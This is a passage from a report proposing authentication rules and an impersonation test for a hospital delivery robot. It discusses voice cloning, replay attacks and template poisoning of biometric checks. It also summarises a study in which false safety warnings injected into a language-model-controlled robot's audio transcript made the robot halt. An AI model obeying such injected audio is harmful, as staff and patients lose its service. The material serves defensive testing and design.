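### People without a device

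Some people cannot use a key when they need the robot. A surgeon in sterile gloves can't take out a phone, and a patient in bed may not have one within reach. Mattukat and Lichter note that passkeys exclude people whose devices don't support them. Even light tags can be a nuisance. In *Measuring Social Contacts in the Emergency Department*, staff complained that tracking tags fell from their pockets and tangled with their stethoscopes.

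The robot could fall back on recognising these people by voice or face, but a visitor can also claim to have forgotten her badge. If the robot accepts either a badge or a voice for the same request, an impostor will choose whichever is easier to fake. The fallback therefore needs to grant narrower permissions than the badge or require a colleague's approval.

### Matching the check to the risk

AuthGuard-R gives each action a risk score, which determines how many people must approve it. In a hospital, for example, one operator can send the robot along a public corridor, but entering a restricted area may also need a supervisor's approval. Disabling a safety device can require approval from a set number of people in a larger group, such as three out of five. The language model cannot lower the score by describing the action differently.

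For the delivery robot, the rules might look like this:

| Request | Required check | What a copied voice alone would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | None | Nothing extra, since anyone can do it |
| Come to the nurses' station | Recognised voice or face | Control over where the robot waits |
| Open the drawer for Reyes's ward | Badge and PIN | Nothing |
| Open a drawer of controlled drugs | Two people, each with a badge and PIN | Nothing |

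Staff may accept this more readily than a strict check on everything. In *Designing privacy-friendly digital whiteboards for mediation of clinical progress*, hospital staff generally accepted security checks that seemed proportionate to the information they protected. They considered swiping a card and entering a PIN quick and simple.

Home voice assistants show how such rules can go wrong. In *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants*, Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues (2026) tested devices from Apple, Amazon and Google in a quiet living room. Before the researchers registered a voice, Amazon's device made a purchase and Google's gave out information about the owner's contacts. After registration, the devices reserved some sensitive commands for the owner, but all three still checked only the wake word, a weakness researchers had found in smart speakers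 in 2020.

Amazon's device offered to learn the voice of a person it did not recognise, and then accepted that person's commands. If a robot let a visitor enrol herself this way, she would not need to impersonate anyone. Adding a user should therefore require at least as much proof as the most sensitive action available to that user.

### Why anyone should be able to stop the robot

A stop command should usually work for anyone, because the person who sees the danger may not be an authorised user. If the robot is about to run over a patient's foot, the patient must be able to stop it. In the earlier invented example, the voice check rejected Reyes 30.9% of the time in the noisy corridor. If stop commands had required that check, it would have blocked nearly a third of his.

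The costs of the two possible mistakes are also very unequal. Let p be the probability that a call to stop is genuine, D the cost of an unnecessary stop and H the cost of ignoring a genuine call. Stopping is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × D, or p > D ÷ (D + H)

If an unnecessary stop wastes two minutes of work and ignoring a real warning does as much harm as losing 2,000 minutes, the robot should stop even if only about one call in 1,000 is genuine. The calculation changes if stopping is dangerous, for example when a robot is supporting a patient's weight. Such a robot should move to a safe position and hold it.

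The stop command must also halt the robot's movement, because a robot that only stopped talking would still hit the patient. *Voice Agents* (2026) points out that silencing a system's speech and cancelling an action it has prepared are separate decisions. The drawer should stay locked during a stop, and only an authorised user should be able to restart the robot. Otherwise the visitor could halt it in an empty corridor and send it somewhere else.

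The price is that a stranger can halt the robot whenever she likes. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, simulated a home robot controlled by one of four language models and inserted short safety warnings into the transcript of what it heard. They compared instructions that might make the models more cautious about such warnings. With the five most effective phrases, the results were:

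| Instruction to the model | Average share of false warnings that stopped the robot |
|---|---|
| Trust what you hear | 67.6% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 11.7% |

Two of the four models stopped more often when told to act only on registered voices than when told to trust everything. A model that receives text cannot compare a voice with a template, so another part of the robot has to do that first. Telling the models to distrust all audio worked better against false warnings, but every model then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. One model also kept pausing to acknowledge the warnings it was ignoring, and false warnings still disrupted its work 98% of the time.

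A hospital could reduce the damage without ignoring anyone's stop commands. It could log each stop, let staff check the robot's camera and restart the robot remotely, and send someone to inspect it after repeated stops. But if a restart takes three minutes and the visitor shouts again two minutes after each one, the robot works for only two minutes in every five. Steinberg and Gal also warn that frequent false alarms could teach staff to ignore real ones. But they point out that anyone close enough to play a warning could block the robot's path instead, so refusing strangers' stop commands would not prevent this kind of sabotage.

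Noise can also hide a genuine call. Xiong and colleagues tested whether voice assistants could pick out important background speech while someone else was talking. The best model caught the relevant detail 62.5% of the time when the background speech was 8 decibels louder than the other voice, and 15.6% when it was 8 decibels quieter. People's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 15.5%. The test did not use stop commands, but the result is a good reason to put a large stop button on the robot as well.

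### Adding another check

A hospital worried about lent badges and takeovers could add continuous recognition, a second factor (a different kind of proof, such as a PIN as well as a badge) or confirmation by a colleague. These measures prevent different problems, and noise affects each differently.

| Added check | What it can prevent | What can still get past it | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
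| Continuous recognition | A stranger taking over after login | A good forgery, or a theft that is over quickly | Missed takeovers, or interruptions for the real user |
| Badge plus PIN | Use of a copied voice or a stolen badge alone | A user who lends both, or a takeover after login | Almost none |
| Confirmation by a colleague | Requests or people that look wrong to the colleague | Hasty approval, or a convincing voice on an intercom | Little on a screen; more by voice |

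Of these, only continuous recognition keeps checking after the drawer opens, but even a response within seconds, as in Yan and colleagues' tests, could come too late to stop a theft. It suits long tasks, such as steering a robot arm, better than a single handover.

Voice recognition could instead serve as a second factor alongside the badge. The hospital might then choose a lenient threshold, since most strangers have no badge. At the lowest threshold in the earlier invented example, the robot would reject Reyes only 2.3% of the time in noise. It would stop 69.1% of badge thieves who spoke in their own voices, but only 30.9% of those who imitated him. Protection against a prepared thief would therefore still depend on how well the voice check resists impersonation. Reyes could also defeat the check by giving the spoken order himself for a colleague who had borrowed his badge.

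A phone can work as a second factor even when a forged voice succeeds. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues fooled Apple's device with one of the cloned voices they tried, but many of its sensitive commands also needed the owner's iPhone nearby. When the device did not recognise a voice asking to send a message, it let the owner confirm on the phone by face or passcode. Reyes could confirm his commands the same way when alarms drown out his voice. The phone should still ask him to approve the specific request, because he may well be near the robot when the visitor speaks to it.

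Confirmation by a colleague works best if that person can see who is at the drawer. An intercom would be a poor substitute, since people in Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues' tests were only slightly better than chance at telling cloned voices from real ones. The colleague also has to answer promptly. Chepuri and Srivastava expect waiting for supervisors to take longer than any of the cryptography, so a hospital would probably reserve this check for rare requests, such as those for controlled drugs or from a nurse who has lost a badge.

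## What would an adequate impersonation test cover?

An adequate test would have people pose as enrolled users in front of the working robot, in the noise and crowding of a real ward, and record everything they got it to do. Genuine users would be tested under the same conditions, because otherwise a robot that obeyed nobody would get a perfect score. No known standard describes such a test for robots, but many of its parts can be taken from standards for other devices. Where a rule below comes from a standard or study, the source is named. The other rules are proposals.

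Most of the borrowed rules come from two documents. The first is ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing whether systems can detect forged traits. ISO/IEC (2023) published the current edition, and *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, 2024) is a Czech edition that includes the English text. The second is *Biometrics Requirements* (FIDO Alliance, 2025), which describes how laboratories certify biometric login systems. The FIDO Alliance is an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords.

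### Commands, users and attackers

Testers should first list the commands that only certain people may give. For the delivery robot, these are commands to open the drawer, change the destination, disclose what the robot is carrying and enrol a new user. The list leaves out stop commands, which anyone should be able to give. If the hospital also requires a badge, testers should run each attack with and without a stolen one, to find out how much protection the voice or face check adds.

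The test should cover the whole robot. Under the standard, testers can examine a forgery detector alone or a full system, in which an impostor also has to pass any image or sound quality checks and match the user's template. A robot also has to decide who spoke.

Ten volunteers enrol as users, and 20 others attack them in five ways:

| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker presents |
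|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Videos of the user at work, and an hour to rehearse | Own voice imitating the user's, and similar clothes |
| Recording | The user's command, recorded from across a room | The recording, played from a phone |
| Cloned voice | One minute of the user's ordinary speech | A synthetic command, played from a phone |
| Cloned voice and face | The same speech, and a photograph from the hospital's website | A synthetic command, with the photograph on a tablet |
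| Willing colleague | The user's help | A clean recording and a close-up video, made for the attacker |

The standard supports including attacks that use copies made with the person's cooperation, because these can be better than copies made without it. It also counts deliberate voice mimicry as an attack, so testers can't group imitators with ordinary impostors. Silicone masks are expensive, so they need a smaller test of their own.

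Each attacker tries the five attacks on five different users, scheduled so that every user faces ten attackers. A small payment for each success, as in Almohamade's maze experiment, would encourage attackers to keep trying. Testers should also log the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge each attack required, because an attack that works after ten minutes with a phone is more worrying than one that takes a month.

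The standard bars enrolled users from acting as attackers in this kind of test, because the system might recognise the person behind the forgery. That rule excludes a likely hospital attacker, a nurse who is enrolled with fewer permissions than Reyes. The test should include a few extra trials with enrolled attackers, to check whether the robot recognises them as themselves.

### The same corridor for everyone

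The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to test genuine users in an environment that closely resembles real use, including its noise, but they may leave out environments that only increase false rejections. A robot test should include those environments, because frequent rejections would tempt a hospital to loosen the threshold.

Loudspeakers could play the same recording of a busy corridor at 45, 55, 65 and 75 decibels, measured at the robot's microphones. Meng and colleagues included levels of 45 and 65 decibels when they tested ArrayID, their method for detecting speech played through a loudspeaker. Testers should fix the noise level and let the signal-to-noise ratio vary. An attacker who holds a phone beside the microphone gets a better ratio than Reyes does from four metres away, and the test should preserve that advantage.

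At each noise level, every attacker tries each attack six times. They stand half a metre, two metres and four metres from the robot, and at each distance they try once alone and once among three people who are talking. Genuine users give the same commands from the same places. Testers should randomise the order so that practice or tiredness doesn't look like an effect of noise.

Gong and colleagues set a precedent for matching conditions this closely. They kept the replays at a similar volume to the genuine speech and, in two of the four places, put the loudspeaker exactly where the person had been. If the attackers' recordings came from a different room, a detector could score well by recognising the room.

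The threshold must also stay the same. The FIDO Alliance requires the manufacturer to set it before testing begins, and a product that switches thresholds in noise must pass at each threshold. If hospital staff can relax the robot's threshold, testers should repeat the attacks at the most relaxed setting.

### How many attackers are enough?

If 20 attackers each tried five attacks six times at each of four noise levels, there would be 2,400 trials. The ten genuine users could give a command four times in each of the 24 combinations of noise, distance and crowding, which would add 960. The attackers could also try once in each combination without imitating anyone, which would add 480. At two minutes each, the 3,840 trials would take 128 hours of robot time.

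The number of genuine trials is based on the Rule of 30, a rule of thumb in biometrics that the standard calls for testers to exceed. If a test produces at least 30 errors and the trials are independent, there is 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. With a false rejection rate of 5%, 960 trials would produce about 48 errors.

Even 2,400 attacks can leave a lot of uncertainty, because each combination of attack and noise level gets only 120. Suppose none of them succeeds. The highest true success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

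(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

where n is the number of independent trials. For more than about 30 trials, p is close to 3 ÷ n.

| Independent trials, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,400 | 0.12% |

Commercial tests can be small too. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* describes a laboratory test of a face-checking product against 100 advanced attacks. Even if the product blocked all 100, such attacks could still have a true success rate of about 3%.

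These limits are too optimistic when one person makes several attempts. An attacker's six attempts share the same voice, technique and victim, so they tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where all six always have the same result, 120 attempts by 20 attackers provide only 20 independent observations, and the limit rises from 2.5% to 13.9%. For cases in between, statisticians use

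effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of attempts per attacker and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.5, the 120 attempts are worth about 34 independent ones, and the limit is 8.4%. Forty attackers making three attempts each would take the same robot time, but their attempts would be worth 60 independent ones and the limit would fall to 4.9%. Additional attackers are therefore worth more than additional attempts. For the same reason, the radio check that rejected all 300 transmissions from one simulated attacker provides little evidence about other attackers.

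FIDO Alliance allows for differences between people when it estimates ordinary error rates. A computer draws people at random from the test group, with repeats allowed, then draws from each person's attempts and calculates the error rate, repeating this process at least 1,000 times. If a few people cause most of the errors, the results vary more, which widens the margin of uncertainty. Testers could apply this method to attacks on the robot by drawing both attackers and users. The method can't help when no attack succeeds, because every draw gives zero. Testers should then use the number of attackers instead. FIDO Alliance uses 80% confidence, which gives lower limits than the 95% used here.

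Repeated attempts also affect the attacker's chances. With a 10% chance per attempt, six independent attempts give

1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%

But the average would also be 10% if two of the 20 attackers always succeeded and the other 18 always failed. In that case, only 10% of attackers would ever get in. The results should therefore include both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of attackers who succeeded at least once.

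The FIDO Alliance recommends disabling limits on repeated attempts during testing so laboratories can collect enough data. The hospital test should do this in the main trials and then switch the limits back on. If the robot locked after three failures, the 47% would fall to 27%, provided the attacker couldn't come back later.

### Attackers who choose their moment

In the main trials, testers decide how noisy the corridor is, but a real attacker can wait for quiet, bring a noisy trolley or come back during a shift change. In a second stage, each attacker should have an hour with the robot and be free to choose when, where and how to try. The corridor noise would rise and fall on a recorded schedule, and attackers could edit a recording or change its volume after each rejection.

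An attacker's freedom to choose the noise level can matter more than improving the forgery. Suppose a recording succeeds 5% of the time at three noise levels and 30% at a fourth. The average is about 11%, but an attacker who knows this and attacks only at the fourth level succeeds 30% of the time.

The highest success rate in a large table can also be due to chance. If all 20 combinations of attack and noise had a true success rate of 5%, the highest measured rate would typically be around 9%. The standard suggests testing in two phases, where testers try many forgeries and then test the successful ones extensively. For the robot, new attackers should carry out the second phase, because the first group's best result may reflect one person's talent.

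The standard requires testers to report what the system tells people after a failed attempt and what happens after the final attempt. A robot's movements can also reveal information. If it turns its head towards the visitor or starts to approach before refusing, she may learn that part of her forgery worked.

The main trials cover attempts to log in, and the other moments of attack need shorter tests:

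- **Enrolment.** The attacker tries to enrol under Reyes's name, or talks while he is enrolling so that her voice enters his template. *HyVox* shows how little stands between enrolment and lasting access: the system adds a speaker by storing one list of 32 numbers, without retraining or changing anyone else's template. Testers should include noise here too, because Meng and colleagues assume that enrolment takes place in silence.
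- **Mid-task.** Reyes gives an order and walks away, and the attacker takes over at a random time.
- **Handover.** The attacker waits where the robot will deliver, or reaches into the drawer after Reyes has opened it.

### Poisoning a template

If a robot updates its templates after each match, as TERESA does, an attacker can try template poisoning by passing as Reyes often enough that the robot comes to accept the attacker without any forgery. The FIDO Alliance has laboratories switch off updating once the system has learned the genuine users, so its tests cannot detect this attack. The hospital test should therefore leave updating on.

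Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) simulated this attack on face recognition in *Biometric Backdoors*. The attacker uses one photograph of the user to compute a coloured pattern for glasses that makes the attacker's face resemble the user's to the recogniser. Each accepted image becomes part of the template, so the next disguise can be weaker. The researchers counted the attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the images of the attacker without the glasses.

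They tested the attack on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, digitally adding the glasses to existing photographs. Success depended heavily on how the system compared faces. After three attempts, the attack had worked on 9–20% of victims when the system compared a new face with the average of the stored images, and on 93–98% when it compared the face with the nearest stored image. After ten attempts, the figures rose to 77–97% and 95–100%. If the attacker didn't know which recogniser the system used, about 15% of attacks succeeded.

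Suppose, as a simplified example, that the visitor's face is 10 units from Reyes's, the robot accepts any image within 4 units, and his template contains ten identical images. If the robot compares new images with the nearest one in the template, she can add one 4 units away and a second 8 units away, and the robot will then accept her own face. If it compares them with the average, her first image moves the average by 4/11 of a unit, and she needs 37 accepted images before the robot will accept her face.

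Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss the attack, because the system's errors with Reyes and with other people hardly changed in the simulation. A physical test could look for it directly:

1. Measure how often the robot accepts Reyes, the attacker and several other people, then save a copy of his template.
2. Let the attacker make ten forged attempts, mixed with normal use by Reyes.
3. After each accepted forgery, test the attacker without a disguise against a frozen copy of the template, so that the measurement doesn't alter it further.
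4. Measure Reyes's false rejections again, and restore the original template before the next attacker begins.

Tests of any defence should also include authorised users whose appearance changes for ordinary reasons, such as hospital staff, who often put on goggles and masks. Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector for updates that move steadily in one direction. It caught more than 99% of attacks after two added images, but its equal error rate was 7–14%, and glasses caused the most difficulty.

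Voice checks may have the same weakness. Meng and colleagues suggest that ArrayID could update itself from a user's daily commands. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) reports success rates of up to 97.49% for a related attack that plants clicking sounds in a recogniser's training data. It describes the effect of planting the clicks gradually as unexplored.

A test of a poisoned system also needs to measure how often ordinary impostors get in. In *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems*, Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues planted a hidden signal in the training data for phones that recognise how people tap and type. Inputs containing the signal were accepted 25–48% of the time. But the poisoning had weakened the systems as a whole, and they also accepted 23–40% of ordinary impostors. In one task the signal gave the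 attack no advantage, since ordinary impostors got in more often than attackers did (32% against 25%).

### What the current standard measures

Several measures in the standard suit the robot:

| Measure | Meaning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate | Share of one type of attack that a verification system accepts; the attacker acceptance rate | Required |
| Impostor attack presentation identification rate | Share of one type of attack for which an identification system returns the victim's name or, in some uses, any enrolled name | Required |
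| Relative impostor attack presentation accept rate | The first measure plus the false rejection rate, at the same threshold | Required for verification |
| Accept rate at a given attack potential | Result for the most successful attack within a given level of skill and resources | Optional |
| Full-system processing duration | Time taken to capture and process a sample | Optional |

A test should report a separate result for each type of attack, because an average can hide a type that the system never detects. ISO/IEC gives an example with ten types. One system detects nine of them every time and the tenth never, so it averages 90%. Another detects 85% of every type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type will always get past it.

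The combined measure in the third row is less useful. In an example from the standard, a system that accepts 41% of attacks and rejects 1% of genuine users scores 42%. A system with the rates reversed would also score 42%, but the first would be easy to attack and the second would be almost unusable, so the hospital needs to see both rates.

Here is how the results for one attack, the recording, might look. The numbers are invented.

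| Noise | Genuine users rejected | Ordinary impostors accepted | Recordings accepted | Recordings accepted, worst-affected user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 decibels | 12 of 240 (5%) | 1 of 120 (0.8%) | 12 of 120 (10%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| 75 decibels | 72 of 240 (30%) | 1 of 120 (0.8%) | 18 of 120 (15%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The robot clearly works worse for genuine users in loud noise. The increase in accepted recordings could easily be chance, since the 95% margin on the difference is about eight percentage points even if all the attempts are independent. To find out whether noise helps this attack, a hospital would need to test more attackers.

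The last column would change the hospital's decision. If every attack independently had a 10% chance of success, a user with six or more successful attacks out of 12 would appear in only about one test in 200. This user is probably easier to impersonate, or happened to face two skilled attackers, and repeating the test with new attackers could show which.

An average acceptance rate can hide the fact that one person is easy to impersonate. The FIDO Alliance requires 15 people for its attack tests and, at the stricter level, allows an acceptance rate of no more than 7% for each type of attack. If testers copied 15 people equally often, a system could accept every forgery of one person, reject every forgery of the other 14 and still pass with a rate of 6.7%.

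### Time, actions and harm

The ISO/IEC standard excludes overall system security from its scope, and its time measures cover only processing. A robot test also needs to record how long impostors went undetected, what they did in that time and what harm resulted.

Almohamade describes one way to count actions. If an impostor is locked out k times, after T₁, T₂ and so on up to Tₖ actions, then

average impostor actions = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) ÷ k

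A matching average measures how many actions genuine users complete before the system wrongly rejects them. A good system has a low average for impostors and a high one for genuine users.

The formula gives no value for an impostor whom the robot never locks out. Suppose the robot locks out 18 of 20 impostors after one action each, while the other two complete 50 actions each before the session ends. The average is 1 if testers leave those two out and 5.9 if they include them. Testers should report how many impostors the robot never locked out, as well as how many actions the others completed.

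Neither this average nor a rating scheme that Almohamade cites depends on what the impostor did. The scheme rates a system "very good" for a user if it never locks that user out and eventually locks out every impostor. Testers should therefore also record whether detection came before the harmful act. For example, a robot that takes 20 seconds to detect the visitor but keeps its drawer locked for the first 25 is safer than one that detects her in four seconds but opens the drawer after three.

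Before the test, pharmacists, nurses and security staff should agree on a scale of harm, which might run from moving an empty robot, through disclosing a prescription, to releasing controlled drugs or injuring someone. Testers would then report how many attacks reached each level. Combining the levels into one score would hide rare but serious attacks. If moving the robot counted as 1 and stealing a controlled drug as 30, moving it thirty times would score the same as one theft. Testers should also record the harm caused by rejecting genuine users, such as how long a patient waited because the robot rejected Reyes.

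### Simulated and physical trials

Simulation can reduce the work the test requires. The FIDO Alliance has laboratories store genuine users' attempts and compare them by computer with other people's templates. A test with 245 people provides 29,890 pairs this way, far more than anyone could arrange in person. The hospital could also save everything the robot's sensors record and use the recordings to try other thresholds.

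Stored recordings work poorly for testing attacks. ISO/IEC warns that forgery detectors often use extra sensors, whose signals are hard to store and replay, and that small changes in hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. Gong and colleagues point out that simulated replays also differ from real ones. Stored recordings also can't show how an attacker would adapt after a rejection.

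A sensible order would be to use simulation to discard weak attacks, run the main trials in a replica corridor, and repeat the most successful attacks in the real hospital at night. After a change to the microphones, cameras or recognition software, testers should repeat at least those attacks on the physical robot.

### Copying real people

A voice clone that gets a robot to open a drawer might also pass a voice check at the volunteer's bank. Testers should therefore ask volunteers which other services recognise them by voice or face, then get separate consent for each kind of copy, since someone may agree to the use of a photograph but not a voice clone.

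The FIDO Alliance requires the templates and recorded attempts in its tests to be encrypted. Its rules also bar a manufacturer from receiving or keeping the test images when a laboratory runs the manufacturer's software. The hospital test should go further. Testers could use voice clones only to speak the test commands, keep the cloning model on a computer without an internet connection, and delete it after the final repeat. They should number any masks and destroy them in front of a witness.

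Staff may find it hard to refuse a manager's request to take part, so an outside team should recruit the volunteers. The team should also keep individual results from the employer, because a nurse whose voice is easy to copy has done nothing wrong. It should tell the users who are easiest to impersonate about their results in private, and the hospital could offer a badge to anyone who asks, without requiring a reason.

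During the physical trials, the robot should carry dummy packages, the bystanders should be volunteers, and a supervisor should hold a stop button. The test should not involve patients or their real prescriptions.

### Passing the test and publishing the results

The pass mark should depend on the command. The FIDO Alliance allows up to 7% or 15% of attempts with each type of attack to succeed, depending on the level of certification. The Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating security products, is stricter. One attack that works repeatedly is generally enough to fail a product, provided the attack needs no more skill and resources than the evaluation allows for. A percentage limit would be enough for calling the robot to the nurses' station, but the stricter rule makes sense for opening a drawer of controlled drugs, because word of a reliable method could spread.

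The published results should include the robot's model and software version, its threshold, the noise recording and the count behind every percentage. They should also describe the attackers' training. ISO/IEC cautions that different testers may get different rates with the same type of forgery, so results without those details are hard to interpret or repeat.

Some material should stay private. The standard allows public summaries to omit sensitive details, such as how testers made a forgery. Testers could give the manufacturer a set period to fix a problem before publishing the method, but nobody should publish the clones, masks or templates. Among only ten users from one hospital, a description such as "a woman in her fifties" could identify the worst-affected person, so the public table should give only that person's rate.

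A shared test would make robots easier to compare. Kamel and colleagues call for standard descriptions of attackers in voice authentication, and ISO/IEC has already drafted a separate part of its standard for mobile devices. A similar part for robots could specify the noise levels, distances and attacks to test, and let each hospital decide which commands to protect.
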